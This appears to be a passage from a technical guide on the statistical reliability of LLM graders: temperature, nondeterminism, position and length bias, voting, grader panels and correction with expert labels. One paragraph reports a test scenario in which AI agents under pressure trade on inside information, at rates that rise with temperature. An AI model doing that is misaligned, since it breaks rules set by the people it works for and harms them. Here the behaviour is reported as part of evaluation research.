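The total variance is 1/4 in both rows. Greedy decoding removes the randomness within each question, but it triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The team gains nothing from greedy decoding if it asks each question once, and it can no longer improve the estimate by asking again.

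In that example the average score stays at 50%. In Miller's second example, the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, and the average also rises, from 67% at $T = 1$ to 75% at $T = 0$. The variance between questions rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. He recommends reading the token probabilities where possible and otherwise sampling several answers. He advises changing the temperature only to study the model at the new setting.

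Miller was writing about the model under test, whose temperature is part of what the team wants to measure. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) show how much that temperature can matter. They gave seven models a scenario in which an AI agent under pressure can trade on inside information, and sampled each model 300 times at every temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. DeepSeek V3.1 made the trade in 5.3% of runs at $T = 0$ and in 53.3% at $T = 0.6$. Three other models refused at every temperature. A team that tested DeepSeek only at $T = 0$ would have badly underestimated the risk to users who run it at 0.6.

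That part of the objection doesn't apply to a grader, because the grader's temperature is part of the measuring instrument and nobody needs to know how the grader behaves at a particular setting for its own sake. The arithmetic still applies to yes/no verdicts, to the extent that many replies are borderline. If nearly every reply has $p$ close to 0 or 1, rounding changes little and the temperature barely matters.

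The effect is also smaller for ratings. If greedy decoding rounded each expected rating to the nearest whole number, it would add about 1/12 to the variance between replies, which is small compared with the variance of 4.0 between the three replies about Australia.

Miller also assumes that the questions are a sample from a larger population. If the team cares only about the 200 replies it has already collected, differences between those replies are not a source of error. Greedy decoding then removes most of the grader's randomness from the average, but it also shifts the mean.

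### Six temperatures and ten repeats

Li and colleagues ran the most systematic test of grader temperature. They used 350 comparisons from MT-Bench, labeled by humans, and 150 from the harder MMLU-Pro, labeled by GPT-5.4. Two open models graded every item in three formats: a pairwise choice, a separate rating of each answer, and a comparison against a reference answer. Each format had one prompt for the verdict alone and one for an explanation followed by the verdict. Running every prompt ten times at each of six temperatures (0.01, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3) took 180,000 calls per grader.

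The published table covers three of the temperatures. On the MT-Bench items, averaged over the three formats, the results were:

| | $T = 0.01$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with human labels** | | | |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, verdict only | 58% | 57% | 55% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, explanation first | 57% | 56% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 27B, verdict only | 56% | 55% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B, explanation first | 54% | 54% | 52% |
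| **Same verdict on consecutive runs** | | | |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, verdict only | 96% | 91% | 77% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, explanation first | 92% | 85% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 27B, verdict only | 99% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B, explanation first | 96% | 89% | 74% |
| **Unreadable verdicts** | | | |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, verdict only | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, explanation first | 3% | 5% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B, verdict only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
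| Gemma 3 27B, explanation first | 0% | 0% | 6% |

As the temperature rose from 0.01 to 1, agreement with people changed by at most a point, while consistency fell by four to seven points. Agreement can hold steady while consistency falls because the verdicts that start to change are mostly on borderline items, where a change is about as likely to correct an error as to introduce one. On the MMLU-Pro items, average agreement with GPT-5.4's labels was 62% at $T = 0.01$, 61% at $T = 1$ and 56% at $T = 3$.

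The effect of temperature also depended on the format. When the graders rated each answer separately, consistency on MT-Bench fell by about 10 points as the temperature rose from 0.01 to 1, compared with less than 3 points for pairwise choices. Li and colleagues turned the two ratings into a winner or a tie, so a one-point change in either rating can change the result.

Agreement at $T = 3$ is probably worse than the table suggests, because the reported figures seem to leave out unreadable verdicts, which the paper's formula counts as disagreements. For Qwen's pairwise choices with explanations, 37% of verdicts were unreadable and the reported agreement was 53%. If the unreadable verdicts were counted as disagreements, 84% of the readable ones must have matched the human labels. A rise to 84% from about 61% at $T = 0.01$ is implausible. If the unreadable verdicts were left out, only about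 a third of the calls returned a readable verdict that matched.

Li and colleagues suggest that voting over several samples at a high temperature may be more robust than one call at a low temperature, but they did not test voting. They also argue that graders reason more thoroughly at high temperatures, citing a few printed explanations. One of these, written at $T = 3$, is weak support because they describe its verdict as a tie, while the explanation ends by preferring the second answer. If the reported verdict and the printed explanation are both accurate, the verdict contradicted the reasoning before it.

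Some of a grader's inconsistency doesn't come from sampling, so lowering the temperature won't remove it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* measured how unstable two Qwen graders' choices were within pairs of responses at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. On hard comparisons, the smaller grader's instability score was 0.379 at both ends of the range, and the larger one's rose only from 0.405 to 0.415.

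Ratings in a sycophancy test show the same pattern. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, a grader rated each of 30 replies five times at each temperature, on a scale from −10 (extreme rejection of the user's view) to +10 (extreme sycophancy).

| | $T = 0$ | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean standard deviation per reply | 0.07 | 0.59 | 1.01 |
| Median standard deviation per reply | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
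| Rank correlation with the intended level | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The spread grew about fifteenfold without hurting the ranking, but these replies were easy to rank because they came from three widely separated levels, written to be strongly rejecting, neutral and strongly sycophantic. In the full set of replies, the average ratings at those levels were −9.2, 6.0 and 9.5. Averaging five ratings with a standard deviation of 1 leaves a standard error of about 0.45, far too small to mix up most replies from different levels. The result is less reassuring for a team comparing two versions of its customer-service model, whose replies might differ by half a point.

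### Why $T = 0$ can still give different verdicts

Repeated calls at $T = 0$ can differ because the logits change slightly from one call to the next. Computers round the result of every addition, so the total depends on the order of the terms. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

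A language model computes each logit from many such sums. *LLM-42* (2026) explains why the order of additions varies. A server processes requests that arrive together as one batch to use the hardware efficiently. The GPU routines choose how to divide a long sum based on the input's size, so the numbers for the same request can be added in a different order in a different batch. The small numerical differences then pass from layer to layer and from token to token.

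An older explanation is that outputs vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. In 2025, He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab argued that this is usually not the cause. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains their argument that each routine can return identical results for inputs of the same shape, but its results change with the batch. Willison (2025) quotes their conclusion that the main cause is varying server load, which changes the batch size. Customers of a commercial service can't control that load.

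These differences matter only if two tokens are nearly tied. But an explanation contains many tokens, and one changed word near the start can lead to a different assessment. This is probably part of why Qwen's explained verdicts matched from one run to the next only 92% of the time when Li and colleagues used $T = 0.01$. At that temperature a logit advantage of 0.05 gives odds of about 150 to 1, so sampling alone could have changed only very close choices. Messina and Scotta's *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* proposes expressing this leftover randomness as a "background temperature", the temperature at which an ideal system would vary as much as the real one does when its temperature is set to zero.

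The insider-trading test by Libert and colleagues shows that a model's output can vary between runs even at $T = 0$. DeepSeek broke the rule in 16 of 300 runs of the same scenario (5.3%), whereas a fully deterministic model would have broken it every time or never.

Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed controls only the random draws. Teams that run an open model on their own hardware can use routines whose results don't depend on the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a mode for SGLang, a program for serving language models. This mode slows the model by about 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for the original version from Thinking Machines Lab. It also accepts a separate seed for each request, which makes results reproducible above $T = 0$ too. A team could grade every reply at $T = 1$ with seeds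 1 to 8 and average the ratings, and anyone with the same setup could reproduce each rating.

### Borderline items in a safety test

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that many teams assume greedy decoding is reproducible and build graders and regression tests on that assumption. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) checked whether verdicts were reproducible in aisev, an open-source program for safety evaluations from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program called its grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, items near the boundary between pass and fail changed verdict, with disagreement of up to about 50%.

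Setting the temperature to 0 made verdicts more consistent between runs, but some still changed. Across 690 calls to models from two providers, one or two of seven borderline items changed verdict, even with a second setting that allowed only the single most probable token. A single run at $T = 0$ can therefore still decide a pass or a fail by chance. The seven items were chosen for being borderline, so they are little evidence of how often an ordinary verdict would change.

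*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also found safety graders that changed their choices between runs at $T = 0$. It suggests that these changes may be harmless in themselves, because they occur when the grader considers two responses about equally safe. It recommends repeating the runs and averaging the results. Making the computation fully deterministic would produce the same verdict every time on a near-tie, but that verdict would be just as arbitrary.

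### Exam marks at $T = 0$

Greedy decoding that is perfectly repeatable on one set of items may not be on another. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had Gemini Flash-Lite mark the programming answers of 570 students in a computer-vision exam, five times per answer. At $T = 0$, each of the 1,687 answers received the same mark all five times. When they repeated the test on a machine-learning exam from another course, only 59.3% of the answers did. Different server loads or more near-ties in the second exam could explain the drop.

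At higher temperatures the marks on the first exam varied more. The median standard deviation per answer was 0.65 points at $T = 0.5$ and 0.76 at $T = 0.7$, on questions worth 11 or 12 points. Averaging the repeats did not make up for it:

| Computer-vision exam | $T = 0$ | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error of the averaged total, out of 35 | 3.38 | 3.51 | 3.60 |

The error is the average distance from the mean of two human graders' totals. Five averaged marks at $T = 0.7$ were slightly further from the human marks than a single mark at $T = 0$. This is weak evidence against averaging, because noise was not the main problem. In its ordinary single run, the same grader marked students 1.78 points too low on average, and repetition cannot correct that. The small increase in error may also come from a shift in the expected mark, like the one in the worked example.

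The result is consistent with the finding that mean ratings beat single ratings when a grader must choose between responses. Much of that benefit comes from breaking ties between whole-number ratings, and exam totals built from several questions rarely need tie-breaking. When the absolute level of a rating matters, the team has to compare temperatures on items with reference labels, because neither $T = 0$ nor $T = 1$ is reliably closer to the experts' ratings.

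The exam study also found that when calls are repeatable, failures repeat too. Fourteen answers on the first exam received no valid mark in any of the five attempts at $T = 0$, but received a valid mark in every attempt at both higher temperatures. The grader had probably kept writing until it hit the length limit, since nearly all the failures with surviving logs ended that way. Raising the temperature for the retry would have been a better fix than sending the same request again.

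### Models without a temperature setting

Some newer models no longer let users choose the temperature. Tamba reports that Anthropic dropped the temperature setting with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. When Habibullah and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 as a grader, they could set the temperature for OpenAI's models but not for Claude. Rao and Callison-Burch found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna accepts only $T = 1$.

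A team that uses a model with a fixed temperature cannot lower it to make a single verdict more repeatable. It can request the verdict without an explanation, which removes one source of variation, or read the token probabilities if the service returns them. Otherwise it has to repeat the calls. Results may also not be comparable with those from an earlier grader that ran at $T = 0$, because the metric can move with the change in temperature as well as the change of model. Regrading a few hundred old replies with the new grader would show the combined shift.

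### One call or several

A low temperature suits a team that can make only one call per reply and must decide something about each one, such as whether to remove it from a training set. If the grader answers only yes or no, one call at $T = 0$ returns the same verdict as a majority vote over very many calls at $T = 1$, except in near-ties. Most verdicts will be the same on a second run, as they were in Yagubyan's test at $T = 0$, which makes it easier to find out why a result changed after an edit to the prompt. However, the team can't see which replies were borderline, because the grader returns "yes" both for a reply with $p = 0.51$ and for one with $p = 0.99$.

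When the grader is called several times per reply, a temperature near 1 is the better choice, because repetition helps only if the calls can differ. In Lail and Markham's test, averaging eight ratings improved accuracy about twice as much at $T = 1$ as at $T = 0$. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that greedy decoding removed the benefit of voting. The argument is stronger for graders that write explanations, since sampled calls cover several lines of reasoning while greedy calls mostly repeat one. These experiments give no reason to go much above 1, where format errors become more common.

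For the average over all 200 replies, though, $T = 1$ can be reasonable even with one call per reply. If every reply had the rating distribution from the start of this section, the noise in single ratings would add a standard error of 0.78/√200, or about 0.06 points, to the average. Greedy decoding would remove that noise but shift the average by 0.70 points. With real replies, the shifts would not all be in the same direction, so some would cancel, but the team can't know how many without sampling.

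## Which errors does repetition leave in place?

Repeated calls locate the grader's expected rating, but experts might rate the reply differently. If the expected rating of one reply is off by a bias $b$, and single ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then an average of $k$ independent ratings has

$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

The square root of this is the typical error. For a bias of 0.4 points and noise of 0.6 points, it falls as follows:

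| Ratings averaged | 1 | 3 | 8 | 20 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

The two terms are equal at $k = (\sigma/b)^2$, which is 2.25 here, so with three or more ratings most of the squared error is bias. Reply C's error is almost all bias, so even a second call barely reduces it.

The grader's bias varies from reply to reply. Grading 200 replies largely cancels this variation but leaves the average bias. If the average bias is the same for the fine-tuned model and the original, it cancels when the team compares them. The errors most likely to mislead the team are therefore tied to something that fine-tuning changed, such as reply length.

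### Order of presentation

Order effects are the easiest bias to measure, because swapping two responses cannot change which is better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports this test on LLMBar, a set of 419 response pairs designed to mislead graders. The graders were four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, all at $T = 0.1$. Reversing the order changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen's verdicts and between 11.7% and 14.7% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. Graders that were more accurate on LLMBar changed their verdicts less often, but the newest MiniMax release had the highest rate of the four, 14.7%.

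Other graders are less consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that swapping the order of the two answers produced inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

The favoured position depends partly on the prompt's layout. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four graders compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian in both orders. One prompt put the article before the two summaries and another put it after them. The table gives the share of pairs on which the grader chose the same position both times:

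| | Article first: chose first summary twice | Article first: chose second twice | Article last: chose first twice | Article last: chose second twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 52% | 1% | 7% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 17% | 10% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% | 12% | 8% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19% | 6% | 11% | 12% |

In seven of the eight cases, the grader more often favoured the summary next to the article. A team therefore can't measure a grader's position bias once and assume it will hold under a new prompt.

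As with votes, the remedy is to make half of the calls in each order and average the results, which requires no extra calls if the team already planned to make several. But balancing cannot produce a preference if the grader had none, so DeepSeek's verdicts with the article first would mostly average out to ties.

Letting the grader declare a tie does not by itself reliably reduce conflicts between the verdicts it gives in the two orders. When Zarei and colleagues added a tie option to the simple prompt, the share of pairs with conflicting verdicts rose in six of the eight cases, often because the grader declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Judging the summaries on four separate criteria had mostly produced more conflicts than the simple prompt, but having the grader first write an analysis of each summary on those criteria and then allowing a tie cut those conflicts by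 44% to 65%. Compared with the simple forced choice, this full procedure reduced conflicts in seven of the eight cases, but they rose from 28% to 36% for GPT-4o-mini with the article first. The full procedure found a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, since most ended in a tie in both orders.

### Length and style

Zarei and colleagues also found that the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although it was typically only 13 or 14 words longer. They then had the models rewrite each summary until it was close to a tenth of the article's length. The average difference shrank to about one word, and the longer summary won 57% of the time. This does not prove the graders were wrong before, because a longer summary can hold more of the article, and no human compared the pairs.

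Yang and colleagues measured verbosity bias by adding a fixed, harmless filler text to responses. The filler makes a response longer without adding information, so a better verdict after padding is an error. Their measure of the bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

A length limit suits summaries, but the customer-service team wants to measure its model's replies as they are. The team can test how length affects ratings by adding neutral filler to a sample of replies and grading them again. If 50 extra words raise the average rating by 0.2 points, and the fine-tuned model writes about 50 words more than the original, then a 0.2-point improvement is not evidence of firmer replies. The team can test the effect of style in the same way, by adding headings and bullet points to replies without changing their content.

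### The wording of the prompt

Two prompts can ask for the same judgement in different words and get different verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests this on 880 items, each with two versions of the instructions, and points out that raw disagreement between the versions also includes the grader's own noise. A small calculation shows how much this matters. If a grader answers "yes" with probability $p_1$ under one wording and $p_2$ under the other, then

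$$\text{disagreement across wordings} - \text{average disagreement within a wording} = (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

If a grader returns "yes" with probability 0.4 under one wording of the prompt and 0.6 under another, two calls disagree 52% of the time when they use different wordings and 48% of the time when they use the same one. Nearly all of the disagreement is noise, yet the choice of wording would move the team's metric by 20 percentage points. Comparing the average verdicts under each wording is therefore better than counting disagreements.

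The format of the prompt can change scores far more than the noise between repeated runs does. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that it moved scores by more than 5 percentage points for one combination of grader and model under test, while the spread between repeated runs was 0.6 points. For a second combination, the effect differed in size and, on hard queries, in direction. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested five kinds of grading prompt on 37 models and also found that the best prompt depended heavily on the model.

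A team can spread its calls over several wordings. If wording alone gives the expected rating a variance of $\tau^2$, and the team uses $w$ wordings equally often, the error becomes

$$\text{mean squared error} = b_{\text{shared}}^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{w} + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Suppose 0.07 of the squared bias of 0.16 in the opening example came from the wording. Averaging eight calls with one wording gives a typical error of 0.45. Spreading the eight calls over four wordings lowers it to 0.39, which is less than even unlimited calls with a single wording could reach. The wordings must all define the same quality, or the average will mix different measurements. The team must also use the same set of wordings for every model it compares.

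### Why votes from one grader add so little

Yang and colleagues also tested majority votes among repeated verdicts from one grader at $T = 0.7$. On LLMBar, the smallest Qwen was right on 46.3% of pairs with one verdict, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The gains were small because it made errors on the same pairs nearly every time. The correlation between the errors of two verdicts on the same pair was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen graders and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax graders, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the two verdicts are always right or wrong together.

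Because the chance of a correct verdict, $q$, differs from pair to pair, the usual voting formula fails if it uses the grader's overall accuracy $p$ throughout. Yang and colleagues instead let $q$ follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1. Its mean is $p$ and the error correlation $\rho$ sets its spread:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

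If $\rho$ is near 0, almost every pair has $q$ close to $p$, and voting works as the usual formula predicts. If $\rho$ is near 1, almost every pair has $q$ close to 0 or 1, and there is nothing for a vote to change. For a grader that is right 70% of the time, the corrected formula gives these accuracies:

| Error correlation | 3 verdicts | 5 verdicts | 9 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
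| 0.2 | 74.5% | 76.5% | 78.4% |
| 0.7 | 70.4% | 70.6% | 70.7% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

When verdicts are as correlated as MiniMax's, voting over nine of them instead of using one raises accuracy by less than one percentage point. The uncorrected formula's predictions differed from the observed accuracy by a median of 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, a broader set of 894 comparisons. Correcting for correlation reduced these errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points. The test slightly favors the corrected formula, because Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation from the same votes whose accuracy they then predicted.

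Because the correction uses a beta distribution, it predicts that voting will help at least a little whenever $p$ is above one half. It could not have predicted the decline that Peng and colleagues found for GPT-OSS-120B.

Having graders debate changed far more verdicts than voting did. When Yang and colleagues had a weak Qwen model and a much stronger model rebut each other for up to three rounds, accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points from the opening round to the final verdict. But their program counted an unreadable opening reply as a vote for response A and did not save the raw replies, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the debate.

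Averaging ratings also leaves some errors in place. In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 90 of its own solutions to problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When given only the problem and the solution, the model gave too much credit to incomplete proofs and almost never gave a mark below 3 out of 7. Averaging several marks did not consistently improve this method or any other they tried, except one that gave more marks for steps that were harder to think of.

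Changing what the grader saw worked much better. Giving it a similar correct solution and a marking scheme made for the problem cut the average error from 1.76 points to between 1.19 and 1.36, depending on how the grader built the scheme. Four different methods using the same model did not make all the same mistakes, and averaging their marks reduced the error further, to 1.11. However, the share of marks within one point of the human mark was slightly lower than with the best single method.

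### Panels of different graders

Yang and colleagues found that the most accurate grader depended on the dataset. It was GLM-5.1 on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM, and mimo-v2-pro on a sample from Chatbot Arena. Newer or larger versions were not reliably better. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a statistically significant gain, both from the smallest Qwen to the next size up. Using a panel avoids depending on one grader's peculiarities, but averaging does not remove errors that the panel's members share.

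Kish's effective sample size, a formula from survey statistics, expresses this as a number of independent votes. For $g$ graders whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{g}{1 + (g-1)\rho}$$

This cannot exceed $1/\rho$, however many graders join the panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families that decided whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to graders choosing the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product data. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu and colleagues measured the error correlation for ratings by small open models, and the last two rows apply the formula to their figures.

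| Panel | Graders | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, five small models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, three stronger members | 3 | 0.71 | 1.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, all six | 6 | 0.78 | 1.2 |

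If the six *JudgeMoE* graders' errors are about equally large, averaging their ratings reduces the typical error by only 10%, and averaging just the best three reduces it by the same amount. Averaging an unlimited number of graders with the same correlation as these six would reduce it by 12%.

The strongest graders shared the most errors in Hossain and colleagues' comparison. GPT, Claude and Grok were each right on about 92% of RewardBench pairs but made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Wrong reference labels may explain some of this, since good graders would all be marked wrong on a mislabelled pair. But their errors were just as correlated on a safety dataset where the three were right only 71% of the time. Adding weaker models to a panel of six strong ones doubled the effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, but this did not make up for the weaker models' frequent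 errors, and the three-member panel was still more accurate on RewardBench (93.3% against 91.5%).

A weak grader can make a pooled rating noticeably worse. Pooling all six *JudgeMoE* graders with equal weights gave an average rank correlation of 0.304 with human ratings, below the 0.341 of the best single grader in each test. Weights learned from human-rated examples raised the pooled correlation to 0.383. On one translation task, keeping only the best two graders and relearning the weights raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.16.

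Kohli's panel was also no better than its best member. It was right on 72.0% of items in one dataset, where the best single model reached 71.8%, and it trailed the best model by 6.5 and 2.5 points in the other two. A panel is still a reasonable choice for a team without reference labels, because the team can't tell which model is best without them. But unanimity is not proof that a verdict is correct, since the nine models were wrong 9% of the time when they all agreed.

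### Correcting a yes/no metric with human labels

Verdicts alone cannot reveal an error that every grader makes. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that, in general, even unlimited yes/no verdicts from any number of graders do not determine how often "yes" is correct. The verdicts do determine which model is better if at least one grader has the same error rates for every model and says "yes" more often when "yes" is correct than when it is not. On scales with three or more levels, even the ranking of models may be impossible to recover.

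A sample of replies that experts have labelled supplies the missing information. The team needs the grader's sensitivity, the share of replies that truly gave in and that the grader flags, and its specificity, the share of replies that held firm and that the grader clears. The flags then come from two sources:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate})(1 - \text{specificity})$$

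Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If the grader flags 30% of replies, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the estimated share of replies that gave in is 0.1/0.7, or 14%. More than half of the flags are false alarms, because replies that held firm are six times as common as replies that gave in. The estimate is valid only if the team measures sensitivity and specificity with the same prompt, temperature and number of votes that produced the 30%.

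Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the labelled sample. Let $r$ be the observed rate among $n$ replies, $\theta$ the corrected rate, $s_1$ the sensitivity measured on $m_1$ replies that gave in, and $s_0$ the specificity measured on $m_0$ replies that held firm. Without some small-sample adjustments, the 95% interval is

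$$\theta \pm \frac{1.96}{s_0 + s_1 - 1}\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{s_0(1-s_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m_1}}$$

With 200 graded replies and 100 labels of each kind, the team's estimate is 14% plus or minus 13 points. After the adjustments, the interval runs from 0% to 27%. Grading more replies shrinks only the $n$ term, so the margin would still be about 10 points with unlimited replies. Nearly all of that remaining margin comes from the specificity estimate. Under Lee and colleagues' allocation rule, the team would label about three times as many replies that held firm as replies that gave in.

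Direct labelling would do better in this case. If experts labelled 200 randomly chosen replies and the team ignored the grader, the margin would be about 5 points. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where human labels alone gave a less variable estimate than the corrected verdicts of any of the seven graders they tested. On AlpacaEval, an easier task for the grader, the corrected verdicts gave a less variable estimate than human labels alone.

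PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, combines the labelled sample with the grader's verdicts. It takes the rate in the labelled sample and adds a fraction of the difference between the grader's average verdict on all replies and its average on the labelled ones. For the team's numbers, this could narrow the margin of error from 5 points to about 4.

### Small or unrepresentative samples

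With few labels, the corrected rate can be less accurate than the raw one. If the team measured a specificity of 0.7 when the true value was 0.8, its estimate would be 0% instead of 14%. With 20 labelled replies that held firm, the team would have about a one-in-five chance of measuring 0.7 or less. The problem is worse with weak graders because the formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. When that number is close to zero, small measurement errors change the result a lot.

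If the labelled replies differ from the new ones only in containing more cases of giving in, the grader's sensitivity and specificity can still be the same for both, and Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays unbiased. PPI++ becomes biased, because it starts from the rate in the labelled sample. But if the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the new replies, perhaps because they are longer or more polite, Lee and colleagues' correction uses the wrong error rates.

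*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing one model's labels for another can cause serious errors. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at recognising errors in Gemma's answers than in Qwen's.

| Gemma minus Qwen, in points | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
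| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Corrected with shared labels | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the raw verdicts were off from the true difference by 17.5 points and the shared correction was off by 37.8, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated the lead. In mathematics, there was no detectable difference between the grader's error rates for the two models, but the shared correction still showed a clear winner when the models were actually tied.

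Fine-tuning on customer-service transcripts probably changes the tone and length of replies, so labels for the original model's replies are a poor guide to the grader's errors on the new one. The team should have experts label a random sample of replies from each model, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and check whether the grader's sensitivity and specificity differ between the two. If the grader performs poorly on either model, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

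## How should a grading budget be divided?

Expert labels address the grader's bias. To reduce the random error that remains, the team can pay for more prompts, more responses to each prompt or more verdicts on each response. For one fixed, already trained model, each rating is a sum:

$$v_{ijl} = \mu + a_i + b_{ij} + e_{ijl}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean rating over all the prompts the team might have used, including the grader's average bias. The shift $a_i$ comes from prompt $i$, $b_{ij}$ comes from the $j$-th response to it, and $e_{ijl}$ is the grader noise in one verdict. The metric averages $N$ values of $a$, $NM$ values of $b$ and $NMk$ values of $e$. If all of these are independent, with standard deviations $\sigma_P$, $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_G$, then

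$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{metric}) = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{NM} + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{NMk}$$

More verdicts per response shrink only the grader term. More responses per prompt shrink the response and grader terms, and more prompts shrink everything. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 point for prompts, 0.6 for responses and 0.6 for the grader:

| Prompts × responses × verdicts | Prompt term | Response term | Grader term | Standard error |
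|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 × 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.131 |
| 100 × 1 × 8 | 0.0100 | 0.0036 | 0.0005 | 0.119 |
| 100 × 8 × 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.104 |
| 800 × 1 × 1 | 0.0013 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.046 |

Collecting eight verdicts per response instead of one barely reduces the standard error, because the noise in 100 separate verdicts already mostly cancels. Even unlimited verdicts per response would leave a standard error of 0.117. Using the same 800 verdicts to grade new responses reduces the error more, and using them to grade responses to new prompts reduces it far more.

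The prompt term disappears if the team cares only about these 100 prompts. The standard errors then become 0.085 with one verdict per prompt, 0.064 with eight verdicts and 0.030 with eight fresh responses. Wang compares this case to a driving theory test with a published list of questions. The prompt term belongs in the calculation if the prompts are meant to test a wider skill.

### How large are the components?

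Zhu and colleagues estimated the components for five models on two benchmarks, using the same five models as graders. Each model answered the 80 MT-Bench questions ten times. It also played the therapist five times in each of the 50 scenarios of MindEval, a test of mental-health support. The variances for three of the models were:

| | Prompt | Response | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MT-Bench (1 to 10)** | | | |
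| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.530 | 0.266 | 1.486 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.634 | 0.076 | 0.564 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.393 | 0.000 | 0.830 |
| **MindEval (1 to 5)** | | | |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.034 | 0.100 | 0.159 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.021 | 0.047 | 0.207 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.061 |

The remainder includes grader noise and also a bias specific to each grader and question, which averaging repeated calls to the same grader would not remove. It is therefore an upper limit on $\sigma_G^2$.

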